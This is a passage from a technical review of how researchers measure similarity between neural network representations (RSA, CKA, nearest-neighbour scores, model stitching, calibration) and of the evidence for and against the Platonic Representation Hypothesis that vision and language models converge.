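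The same models also usually learn from both text and code. Llama 3.1 learned from the two together, and CodeLlama started from the weights of Llama 2, which had also learned from both. Their training data includes tutorials and answers to programmers' questions, which place code next to explanations of it. Shared features in these models therefore show that one network can connect text and code, but not that learning from either alone would lead to the same representation. Jin and Rinard avoided this problem by training their transformer without English prose, but they didn't compare it with a network trained on language.

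A better test would train one network only on prose and another only on code with no comments and with meaningless names in place of English ones. Very little research of this kind exists. The closest study, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026), trained 25 small GPT-2 models, each on one of five kinds of data: simple stories, Python, C, assembly language, or machine code, which contains almost no English. All the models used the same tokenizer, and Parra compared their representations with recordings of human brain activity.

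The models trained on stories arranged their representations differently from those trained on code, and matched the brain recordings more closely on one benchmark. A second benchmark showed no reliable difference between language and code, and on a third, training on language brought no benefit. The representations in the models trained on machine code varied along only about three effective dimensions, so they could be similar across copies trained from different random starts without being very rich.

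Parra also retrained only the code models' embeddings on English. This improved their match with the brain recordings more than the same amount of retraining on their own kind of code. Part of the difference between the code and language models seems to come from the starting vectors for English words, which training on code had done little to shape. The later layers, though trained only on code, could make some use of better vectors. But these comparisons with brain recordings don't show whether a code network represents a program the way a language network represents a description of what that program does.

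## How similarity between two representation spaces is measured

To find out whether a network trained only on code and one trained only on prose represent things alike, researchers must compare two sets of vectors with no shared coordinate system. One network may represent each item with 768 numbers and the other with 4,096. Even two spaces with the same number of dimensions may differ by a rotation, which changes the coordinates but not the angles or distances between vectors.

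Neuroscientists faced this problem when they tried to match the units of a computer model to the channels of a brain recording. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed comparing the relations between items instead. For each system, the method tabulates the distance between every pair of items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 distances, however many dimensions the space has, so the distance between "cat" and "dog" in one system can be compared directly with the distance between them in the other. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), such a table shows which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down.

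The two systems can take different kinds of input, as long as the items come in pairs. An image network can process 1,000 photographs while a language network processes their captions. Item 7 is then a photograph in one space and its caption in the other.

### Three scores

Let x₁ to xₙ be one network's vectors for the n items and y₁ to yₙ the other's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Naik and colleagues applied to CodeBERT, ranks the distances in each space from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks:

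RSA = rank correlation between d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs i < j

The distance d can be ordinary or based on the cosine. The score runs from −1 to 1. It stays the same if you rotate a space, enlarge it uniformly, or distort it in any way that keeps the distances in the same order.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. In its linear form, one first shifts each set of vectors so that its average is zero, then takes the dot product of every pair of items, Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ in one space and Lᵢⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ in the other:

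CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all i and j. The result is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long vector, and it lies between 0 and 1. CKA is also unchanged by rotation and uniform scaling, but stretching a space along one axis changes it.

Some older scores also ignore stretching, which the next layer's weights could undo. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a score can't tell one representation from another if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are items, because stretching and shearing can then generally move the items to any positions. They also argued that the size of a direction carries information, since networks trained from different random starts have similar large directions. CKA weights each direction by its variance in both networks. If two networks share two directions, and the first has ten times the variance of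 the second in both networks, the first counts a hundred times as much.

To test the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different random starts and used each score to find the layer in one copy that corresponded to a given layer in another. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the older scores based on canonical correlation. On transformers, however, all the scores did reasonably well.

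The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score keeps much less information. For each item i, one finds the k closest other items in each space, N(xᵢ) and N(yᵢ), and averages the share they have in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |N(xᵢ) ∩ N(yᵢ)| / k

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour metric ignores rotation, scale, the neighbours' distances and order, and everything outside the nearest k. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, preferred it to CKA partly because they doubted that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, matters much. They had also seen only a weak trend with CKA, so their choice of metric was not independent of the results.

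### Five items, three verdicts

Suppose three networks each place five items along a single line:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 29 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 29 |
| C | 23 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

B is the same as A except that the cat and the van have changed places. In C, the cat and dog are still together, as are the car and van, but the volcano lies between the two pairs instead of far from both.

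In one dimension, linear CKA is simply the square of the ordinary correlation. The average position in A is 8, so the centred positions are −8, −7, −4, −2 and 21. In B they are −2, −7, −4, −8 and 21. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives 538, and each list multiplied by itself gives 574, so CKA is (538/574)² = 0.88. The same steps for C, and the other two scores with k = 1, give:

| Comparison | RSA | Linear CKA | Nearest neighbour |
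|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1 |

A is much more similar to B than to C by CKA, but more similar to C by the neighbour score. The volcano accounts for most of the high CKA between A and B, contributing 441 of the 538. Without it, their CKA falls to 0.34. No item has the same nearest neighbour in A as in B. The cat's is the dog in A and the car in B, and even the volcano's changes from the van to the cat. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in C as in A, although the overall layouts have almost nothing in common.

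A claim that two networks "represent things similarly" is therefore incomplete without a specified score. RSA and CKA compare the overall arrangement of items in the two spaces, while the neighbour score measures how much each item's nearest neighbours overlap between them.

### Joining two networks together

None of these scores tests whether either network uses the structure that it measures. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, comes closer by running one network on the other's representations. The researcher takes the early layers of one network, the sender, and the later layers of another, the receiver, and puts a simple map s between them:

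output = receiver's later layers( s( sender's early layers(input) ) )

Both networks stay frozen, and only s is trained on the task. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) measures the result by the stitching penalty, the stitched network's error minus the receiver's own. If the receiver gets 8% of images wrong and the stitched network 9%, the penalty is one percentage point. A negative penalty means the receiver performs better with the sender's early layers than with its own.

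The map has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could learn the task by itself. To check that their map was simple enough, Bansal and colleagues also stitched in an untrained network with random weights. The stitched network performed much worse, especially when the networks were joined at later layers.

Stitching has some advantages over CKA. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA with the original even though no information is lost, but a stitch can learn to ignore the noise. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, while CKA can only show that they differ. A stitching penalty of one percentage point is also easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8.

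But a stitched network can work even when the two layers represent things differently. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of a small image network could often stand in for a much earlier layer of another. They suspected that the map was producing a different representation from the one the receiving network normally uses, and that this happened to give similar outputs. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) supports this suspicion. Maps trained on the task produced activations unlike any the receiving network normally has, and by this test a layer could even seem less similar to itself than to other layers. The paper recommends training the map to reproduce the receiving network's own activations before checking whether the stitched network works.

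Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give a counterexample in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They stitched a sender trained only on plain coloured squares, one colour for each of ten classes, to a receiver that classified greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. They trained and tested the map between them on coloured squares, and the stitched network scored 100%, though its input contained no digits. Random vectors in ten clusters, which came from no network, also worked. The map apparently only had to send each cluster to some activation that the receiver classifies as the right digit.

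The stitched network was doing a different task from the receiver's original one, which is not the usual procedure. Smith and colleagues also followed the usual procedure, using images where each digit always had its own background colour. A sender that classified by colour again passed as compatible with a receiver that classified by shape. Successful stitching therefore shows that the sender separates the inputs in a way the receiver's later layers can use, but not that both networks detect the same things. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* traces this limitation to the fact that ordinary stitching doesn't account for which changes to an input each network ignores, and proposes a version that does.

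### What unrelated networks score

A similarity score of 0.3 means little unless we know what two unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for CKA, that baseline depends on width, the number of dimensions.

CKA is above zero even when both spaces consist of independent random numbers. With a limited number of items, any coordinate of one space will have a small accidental correlation with any coordinate of the other. These correlations are as often negative as positive, but CKA squares them, so they add up instead of cancelling. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the spaces have d₁ and d₂ dimensions, the expected sum of squared covariances over n items is d₁d₂/(n − 1). If both spaces have d dimensions and the random numbers have equal spread in all directions, CKA after normalisation is about d/(n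 + d). With 1,024 items, that gives 0.11 for 128 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096.

Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the baseline but makes it harder to calculate. The problem remains when two networks do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items and a fixed true similarity below 1, measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows. In a space with many dimensions, a few items tend to be almost equally far apart, so any two such spaces look alike.

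The neighbour score has a much smaller baseline, which doesn't depend on width. If the spaces are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in the first space has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k neighbours in the second, since there are n − 1 candidates. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. RSA's baseline stays near zero because chance correlations between the two sets of ranks can be negative as well as positive.

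A separate problem is that deeper networks can score higher by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks should correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. The more pairs they compare, the higher the best chance score will be. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 144 pairs from two 12-layer networks would average about 0.15, and the best of the 2,304 pairs from two 48-layer networks about 0.17. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth. Deeper networks also tend to be wider. A plot of raw CKA against model size could therefore slope upwards even if the larger models were no more alike.

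### Calibrating a score

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance produces for the particular networks being compared:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired items. Call it s.
2. Shuffle the second network's vectors, so that "cat" in one space is paired with, say, "van" in the other, and compute the score again. Each space keeps its width and its internal arrangement, and only the correspondence between them is lost.
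3. Repeat this K times with new shuffles. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Put the K shuffled scores and s in order from smallest to largest. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05, and let τ be the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores.
5. Rescale s so that τ becomes 0 and the maximum possible score, usually 1, stays at 1:

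calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

Suppose two narrow networks have a CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.12, and two wide networks have a CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50. Their calibrated scores are 0.18/0.88 = 0.20 and 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, so the narrow pair now scores higher. Calibration barely changes a neighbour score of 0.15 with a threshold of 0.012, which falls to 0.14. This is one reason calibration changes the evidence for convergence between real vision and language models much more for CKA than for neighbour scores.

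The same shuffles give a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1)

If the reported score is the highest of many layer pairs, each shuffled score must also be the highest of those pairs. For each shuffle, one applies the same new order to every layer of the second network, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs and keeps only the highest. The threshold τ then comes from these maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest would inflate the score again.

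Calibration gives nearly the same results as one of the corrected formulas that already existed for CKA, but it works for any similarity score. It assumes that the items are interchangeable. If the data contain ten photographs of each of 100 animals, the threshold may be wrong unless the shuffling preserves those groups. A calibrated score above zero rules out only chance as an explanation for the similarity. Two image networks could get such a score just because both separate dark photographs from bright ones.

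### How fine a comparison is

Calibration doesn't show how detailed the agreement is. For the neighbour score, that depends on the number of neighbours, k, as a share of the number of items, n. In the five-item example, A and B score 0 with k = 1 and 0.7 with k = 2. With k = 4 they score 1, because every other item counts as a neighbour.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, explain why the number of items matters as much as k. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so an image network and a language network will both pick it. In a larger collection, the image network might pick a car in the same pose while the language network picks a caption about the same model of car, so the two disagree even though both matches are sensible.

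Adding items while keeping k fixed can lower the score greatly. Two networks might agree perfectly on which of 50 equal-sized categories each item belongs to, but arrange the items within each category independently. With 1,000 items, each category has 20, so an item's ten nearest neighbours in both spaces come from the same 19 other items. The expected score is 10/19, or 0.53, far above the chance level of 0.01. With a million items, each category has 20,000, and the expected score with k = 10 falls to 10/19,999, or 0.0005. The networks are as alike as before, but the comparison now measures finer detail within categories, on which they never agreed. If k also grows a thousandfold, to 10,000, the expected score is 0.50.

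Correcting for chance hardly changes this, since the formula Koepke and colleagues use, (s − k/n) / (1 − k/n), turns 0.53 into 0.52. A high neighbour score on about a thousand items can therefore come entirely from agreement on broad categories. Testing for finer agreement requires either a much denser collection of items or fewer neighbours (a smaller k).

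## The case that vision and language models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues make the best-known claim about convergence, that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even if they differ in training objective, data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same scene, and a network that learns from enough of either might recover something about the scene. The evidence for the hypothesis is mainly neighbour scores for about a thousand items.

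The hypothesis is that separately trained networks already represent things alike to some degree, that their representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, and that they are converging on a model of the real world. Huh and colleagues use "model of the world" to mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that produce the data, or roughly, of which events tend to occur together.

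The last claim needs its own evidence, because networks could agree without being right. Bansal and colleagues had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way. But networks might learn the same distortions from the web, or resemble each other because people design them alike. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, noting that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware. They also limit the hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

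### The original comparisons

In one experiment, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with each other. They first tested the models on 19 image classification tasks. A model counted as solving a task if a linear probe on its representations reached at least 80% of the best score that any of the 78 achieved. They then grouped the models by how many tasks each had solved, and calculated the average neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs from the Places-365 collection and ten neighbours per photograph. Representations were more alike among models that solved more tasks.

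Part of this trend may come from the training data. Many of the 78 networks were small, and each of these was trained on a different set of images, some synthetic. Networks trained on different artificial patterns could easily be both weak and dissimilar. This still fits the hypothesis, because photographs all sample the same world, unlike artificial patterns, but it makes the result less surprising.

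The other experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included models trained to classify images, models trained on unlabelled images, such as Meta's DINOv2, and versions of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest neighbour score.

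A language model's alignment with the vision models rose roughly linearly with its ability to predict ordinary web text. Larger and better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models. CLIP had the highest alignment scores, as expected from its training, but its scores fell after further training on image classification alone.

The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, so an image and its caption shared at most 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. That is well above chance, even allowing for the choice of the best layers, but far below the score of about 0.53 that models would get if they agreed perfectly on 50 broad categories and on nothing else. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

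The trend also depends on the measure. With a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours, it became clearer as the number of neighbours was reduced. Its continuation in newer language models is disputed. Koepke and colleagues find that it levels off, while *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it persists if the captions are clean and informative.

Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. One would expect this if alignment measured how accurately a model represents the world, but also if larger, better-trained models score higher on everything. The result therefore adds little support for the claim about reality.

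### How much the captions hold the score down

Two models can't represent information alike if only one of them receives it. Huh and colleagues ask how words could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. Their theoretical argument strictly holds only if images and text each preserve all the information about the underlying events. Otherwise, they suggest, the information that images and text share may limit how closely the models can align.

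One test of whether brief captions lower alignment scores used photographs with very detailed descriptions, which a Llama 3 model summarised at several lengths. Longer captions gave higher scores, averaged over all the models. This suggests that part of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from what captions leave out rather than from how the networks represent things, though the test doesn't show how large that part is.

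Combining several short captions has a similar effect. He, Trott and Khosla (*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, 2025) took 1,000 photographs with five human captions each and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten paraphrases per photograph. They averaged a language model's vectors for each photograph's captions, then fitted a linear regression to predict these averages from a vision model's vectors. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values on photographs not used to fit the regression, so it isn't comparable with the 0.16.

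The score rose with each extra caption, up to about ten. Averaging several synthetic images for one caption also raised it, up to about seven. When the researchers shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer matched their photographs, the score stayed near zero however many they averaged.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) offers a way to understand this. It treats a caption's vector as the sum of a part that depends on the scene and a deviation specific to that caption. If the scene part has variance S, each deviation has variance D and the deviations are independent, then after averaging m captions

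share of variance due to the scene = S / (S + D/m)

If S and D are equal, the share is 50% for one caption, 83% for five and 91% for ten, so most of the gain comes from the first five captions. Paraphrases tend to leave out the same details, which would make the real gain smaller.

Averaging captions mainly helped when the regression was predicting the caption vectors, and averaging images mainly helped when it was predicting the image vectors. Averaging therefore seems to remove noise from whatever the regression has to predict, which makes existing agreement easier to detect. It doesn't show how extensive that agreement is, although the result taken at face value means that comparisons using one caption per image underestimate how much vision and language models have in common.

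The agreement may also depend less on the meaning of whole sentences than it appears to. Averaging across several captions raised the score even when the captions were reduced to their nouns or had their words scrambled, perhaps because together they name more of what is in the picture. In the main set of models, scrambling the words didn't make captions worse at predicting image vectors, but it made images much worse at predicting caption vectors. In three other families of language models, scrambling lowered both scores.

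Other tests by He and colleagues suggest that content matters more than appearance. Rotating the photographs by 15 degrees or making them grey had little or no effect, while cutting out the objects lowered the scores considerably. When people chose between two images generated from the same prompt, the ones they preferred also aligned better with the prompt. He and colleagues caution that their measures are descriptive and don't prove that the models process information in the same way or that one could replace the other.

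### Colours in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues used colour to test what the shared representation might consist of. Their theory predicts that some networks learn a quantity called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(A, B) = log( p(A, B) / (p(A) p(B)) )

For example, suppose orange and red each make up 10% of the pixels in a set of images. If the colors in a pair of pixels were independent, the first would be orange and the second red 1% of the time. If this happens 2% of the time, their PMI is log 2, or about 0.69.

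For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels no more than four pixels apart and counted how often each pair of colours occurred. They treated colours with a high PMI as close together and found the three-dimensional arrangement that best fitted these distances. For text, they put 20 colour words into simple sentences such as "This color is red" and calculated the distances between the vectors for them in each of two language models trained on text alone.

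All three arrangements roughly matched CIELAB, a standard map of colours in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence for the claim about reality, because it tests the representations against something outside the networks. It suggests that people's use of colour words has much of the same structure as the colours in photographs. However, 20 words is a small sample, and the arrangement for images came from a table of pixel counts rather than a vision network. The study therefore shows that images and text contain similar information, but not that vision and language networks both learn to represent it that way.

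### Connecting a vision model to a language model

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, used model stitching to test whether a language model can use a vision model's representations. They trained a linear map P to connect an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. If e is one of the encoder's output vectors, GPT-J receives

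p = Pe

as though p were the embedding of a token. An image takes up between 2 and 196 such positions, depending on the encoder, followed by the words "A picture of", and GPT-J writes the rest. The map learned from a collection of about three million captioned images.

The three encoders had received different amounts of help from language. CLIP had learned from full captions, and NF-ResNet50 from category labels. BEIT had learned only to fill in hidden parts of images. The researchers scored captions by how well they matched people's, with more weight on informative words. They also checked how often a caption named the right animal, out of 50 kinds, and how well GPT-J answered questions about images after seeing four examples:

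| Image encoder | Caption score | Animal named | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet50 | 28.5 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | 18.9 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | 5.0 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| None | – | – | 37.0% |

BEIT matters most here because it had learned nothing from language. Its captions were far better than those from an untrained encoder. When they named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one, and on this measure BEIT was about as good as CLIP. But GPT-J answered questions worse with BEIT's input than with no image at all. Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and purely visual ones mostly share only coarse perceptual properties, such as an animal's habitat or whether it has flippers. After further training on classification, BEIT's caption score rose to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's. Much of the fit between vision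 and language therefore came from learning the categories that people have names for.

The experiment appears to show that a linear transformation can convert some visual information into a form a text-only model can use. The evidence is stronger than in the stitching experiment with coloured squares, because the output is open-ended text rather than one of ten classes. But the transformation learned from millions of captioned images which visual vectors go with which words, so the two spaces may not have been arranged alike beforehand. Merullo and colleagues point out that GPT-J may guess. After writing "the beach", it might add a sandcastle it never detected. They also didn't control for the number of positions each encoder used.

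*Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) also trained linear maps between frozen models, in both directions. A linear map can stretch a space as well as rotate it, so aligning two models with a rotation alone would be better evidence that they share an arrangement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that a rotation approximately aligns language and vision models.

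### Matching pictures to words without any pairs

If the two spaces really have the same arrangement, it should be possible to work out which picture goes with which word without seeing any examples. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried this with more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. They averaged a vision model's vectors for all the images in a class, such as cats, and a language model's vectors for several phrases about it. They then looked for the assignment of words to image classes that minimised

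Σ (image distance between i and j − text distance between their assigned words)²

over all pairs of classes i and j. Suppose the image distances are 1 between cats and dogs, 4 between cats and planes and 5 between dogs and planes. The matching text distances are 1.2, 4.1 and 4.8. The right assignment has a total error of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09, while swapping the words for cats and dogs gives 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.49. If cats and dogs were equally far from planes in both spaces, nothing would distinguish the two assignments.

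Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments, and a random assignment gets 10% of the classes right on average. Most of the models did better. DINOv2's best results were 80% on one set of ten classes and 100% on another. Schnaus and colleagues also sorted unlabelled images into ten clusters and matched each cluster to a word, which classified up to 51.1% of the images correctly.

Such results would mean that the distances alone share enough structure to link pictures to words. The evidence for this is good only for small sets of distinct classes. For larger problems, the researchers first selected the classes whose distances agreed best, which required knowing the correct pairs. Matching was often accurate for up to about 40 of these selected classes, but accuracy fell with more. The researchers conclude that existing models can't be used to match arbitrary concepts, partly because vision and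 language models represent some classes differently. Their method also becomes too slow as classes are added, because its computing time grows with the fifth power of their number.

Some of the common structure may not require learning. In a separate test on individual images and captions, Schnaus and colleagues found that alignment fell steadily as they shuffled more of the pairs, even with untrained vision networks or raw pixel values. The scores for these were lower than for trained networks, but higher than for shuffled pairs. The researchers suggest this is because related scenes often have similar colours. Many animals, for example, appear against green landscapes.

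In the ten-class experiments, alignment depended more on the type of training than on the size of the vision model. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) similarly reports that an encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better than language models 660 times larger did.

### Translating between text embeddings

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attempted a harder kind of unpaired matching, though between text models. An embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector. The researchers trained a network called vec2vec to translate between the vectors of two such models, using a million passages for each model, with none in common.

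Vec2vec has no correct translations to learn from, so it relies on other constraints. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and vec2vec is trained to produce translations that the second network mistakes for real vectors. Translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the dot products between vectors. Removing any one of the main components made the translations useless for identifying passages.

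In tests between models with different architectures, the translated vector was closer to the right passage's vector than to any of 8,191 others in 82–100% of cases. Without translation, the success rate was about zero. The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.74–0.87 to the correct ones. The highest similarity in the tests, 0.92, came from two models that were both based on BERT, whose vectors could already identify the right passage without translation.

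Jha and colleagues see this as evidence for a "strong" Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in which the structure that models share is enough to learn a translation between them without paired examples. Their version is also narrower than the original, because it covers only networks with the same modality and training objective. If it is right, text embedding models arrange passages so similarly that two models' spaces can be lined up by their overall shapes.

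Both sets of training passages came from the same collection of Wikipedia-based questions and answers, which makes the shapes easier to match. On medical records, the success rate between different architectures was only 1–60%. Training was also unreliable. In a test with unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy. The main results come from the best of several runs. Jha and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound that better methods could raise. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) has since replaced the translator with linear transformations.

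They also tried to match text with images through CLIP. They trained a vec2vec only on text to translate a text model's caption embeddings into CLIP's space, then searched there for the matching photograph among 5,000. The photograph was among the top 16 results for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP processed the captions itself. The 23% is far above chance, but CLIP had already learned the link between words and pictures from captioned images.

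## Harder tests of the vision and language result

The neighbour scores behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis came from about a thousand images with one caption each and language models that are now old. Several papers from 2026 repeated the comparison with more images, newer models, better captions or corrected scores. Their conclusions seem to contradict each other, partly because the researchers disagree about how much two networks must have in common to count as converging.

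### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images and captions but looked for their neighbours in two much larger collections. One had a million captioned images from Wikipedia, and the other had 15 million from LAION, a collection gathered from the web. They removed duplicates that any two models would have picked as neighbours, then compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA 3B.

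With ten neighbours per item, the score fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in the largest. With one neighbour per item, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, which means that about one item in 17 had the same nearest neighbour in both models in the original collection, and about one in 1,000 did in the largest. Most of the matches left in the larger collections were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

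A larger collection might make it harder for any two models to agree, so the researchers also measured a same-modality baseline, the score between two models that process the same kind of data. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA chose the same nearest neighbour 59–62% of the time, whatever the size of the collection, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so 35–45% of the time. DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, which were trained very differently from each other, agreed less often. No same-modality score fell by more than half as the collection grew, while the score between vision and language fell about fiftyfold.

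The drop also persisted when the researchers chose the best layers again for each collection, and when they replaced either model with another. They then had Gemini rewrite the captions for the million Wikipedia images to an average of 478 words. This raised the scores but did not prevent the drop.

The score stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, which is ten neighbours among 1,024 items and 150,000 among 15 million. One would expect this if vision and language models agree about broad categories but mostly disagree about which items within a category are most alike. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a language model with a video model and with an audio model, using collections of up to 100,000 items.

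### Calibrated scores and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues kept the original 1,024 images but used their shuffling method to remove the similarity that width and depth produce by chance. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models, then measured how strongly each score was correlated with the language model's ability:

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
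|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard small-sample correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance would explain, by both CKA and the neighbour score. But calibration removed most of the evidence that CKA rises as language models improve. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the second row suggests that even this may be partly an artefact.

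Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named for Aristotle's interest in how things relate to one another. It holds that networks are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships". They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. It is a weaker claim, because two networks can place the same items near each other and still differ in their overall arrangement.

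They also argue that networks agree about which items are close but not about how close they are. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that gives weight only to pairs within a chosen distance. At the shortest distance they tried, calibrated scores were about zero, but uncalibrated scores were close to 1, presumably because almost every item counted as similar only to itself. Shuffling the pairs would then hardly change the score, so the test could have missed real agreement about distances.

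Koepke and colleagues object to calling this agreement "local". Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, and at that proportion their own scores reflected broad categories. Gröger and colleagues varied the number of neighbours only from ten to 100, or about 1% to 10%, so they did not test finer agreement. The objection is sound on this point, but it does not undermine the finding that agreement at this coarse level rose with the ability of the language models tested, even after calibration.

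### Whether better language models still align more

All the language models in that calibrated test came from the older BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. To see whether the trend has continued, Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to 19 models from the original study, predicting each model's alignment with DINOv2 from its score on a benchmark. They then used the line to predict the alignment of 36 newer models, and measured its success by

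R² = 1 − (squared error of the line) / (squared error of guessing the newer models' average)

A perfect prediction gives 1. A negative value means that one would do better by ignoring the benchmark and guessing the average every time.

The line had some success when the benchmark was predicting Wikipedia text (0.49) or choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions (0.30). It failed on science questions (−0.58), general knowledge (−0.66), logical reasoning (−1.41) and school mathematics (−1.75). On these four tests, models that beat the best of the original group did not align more closely with DINOv2. When the researchers looked only at newer models without chat or reasoning training, the line failed on all six benchmarks, so such training can't fully explain the failures. The line also failed on all six when they replaced the neighbour score with calibrated RSA or CKA.

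*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, from November 2026, suggests that poor captions hide the trend. It compares 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between alignment and general knowledge, as measured by the MMLU benchmark, depended on the captions:

| Captions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |
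| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, detailed and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The first of these correlations could easily be due to chance. The last indicates that a caption's length matters less than whether it describes what is in the picture. On the full DOCCI captions, alignment also correlated with performance on science questions (0.73), but not reliably with performance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Huh and colleagues had reported that better-aligned models were better at mathematics, but neither re-test supports extending that link to newer models.

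The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because finding a correlation across all the models is a weaker test than predicting the newer ones. The 21 models range from BLOOMZ, which is old and relatively weak, to recent ones such as Qwen3. If alignment rose at first and then levelled off, the older models would still produce a positive correlation. Neither group reports fitting a line to older models on the DOCCI captions and testing it on newer ones, which would show whether better captions restore the trend.

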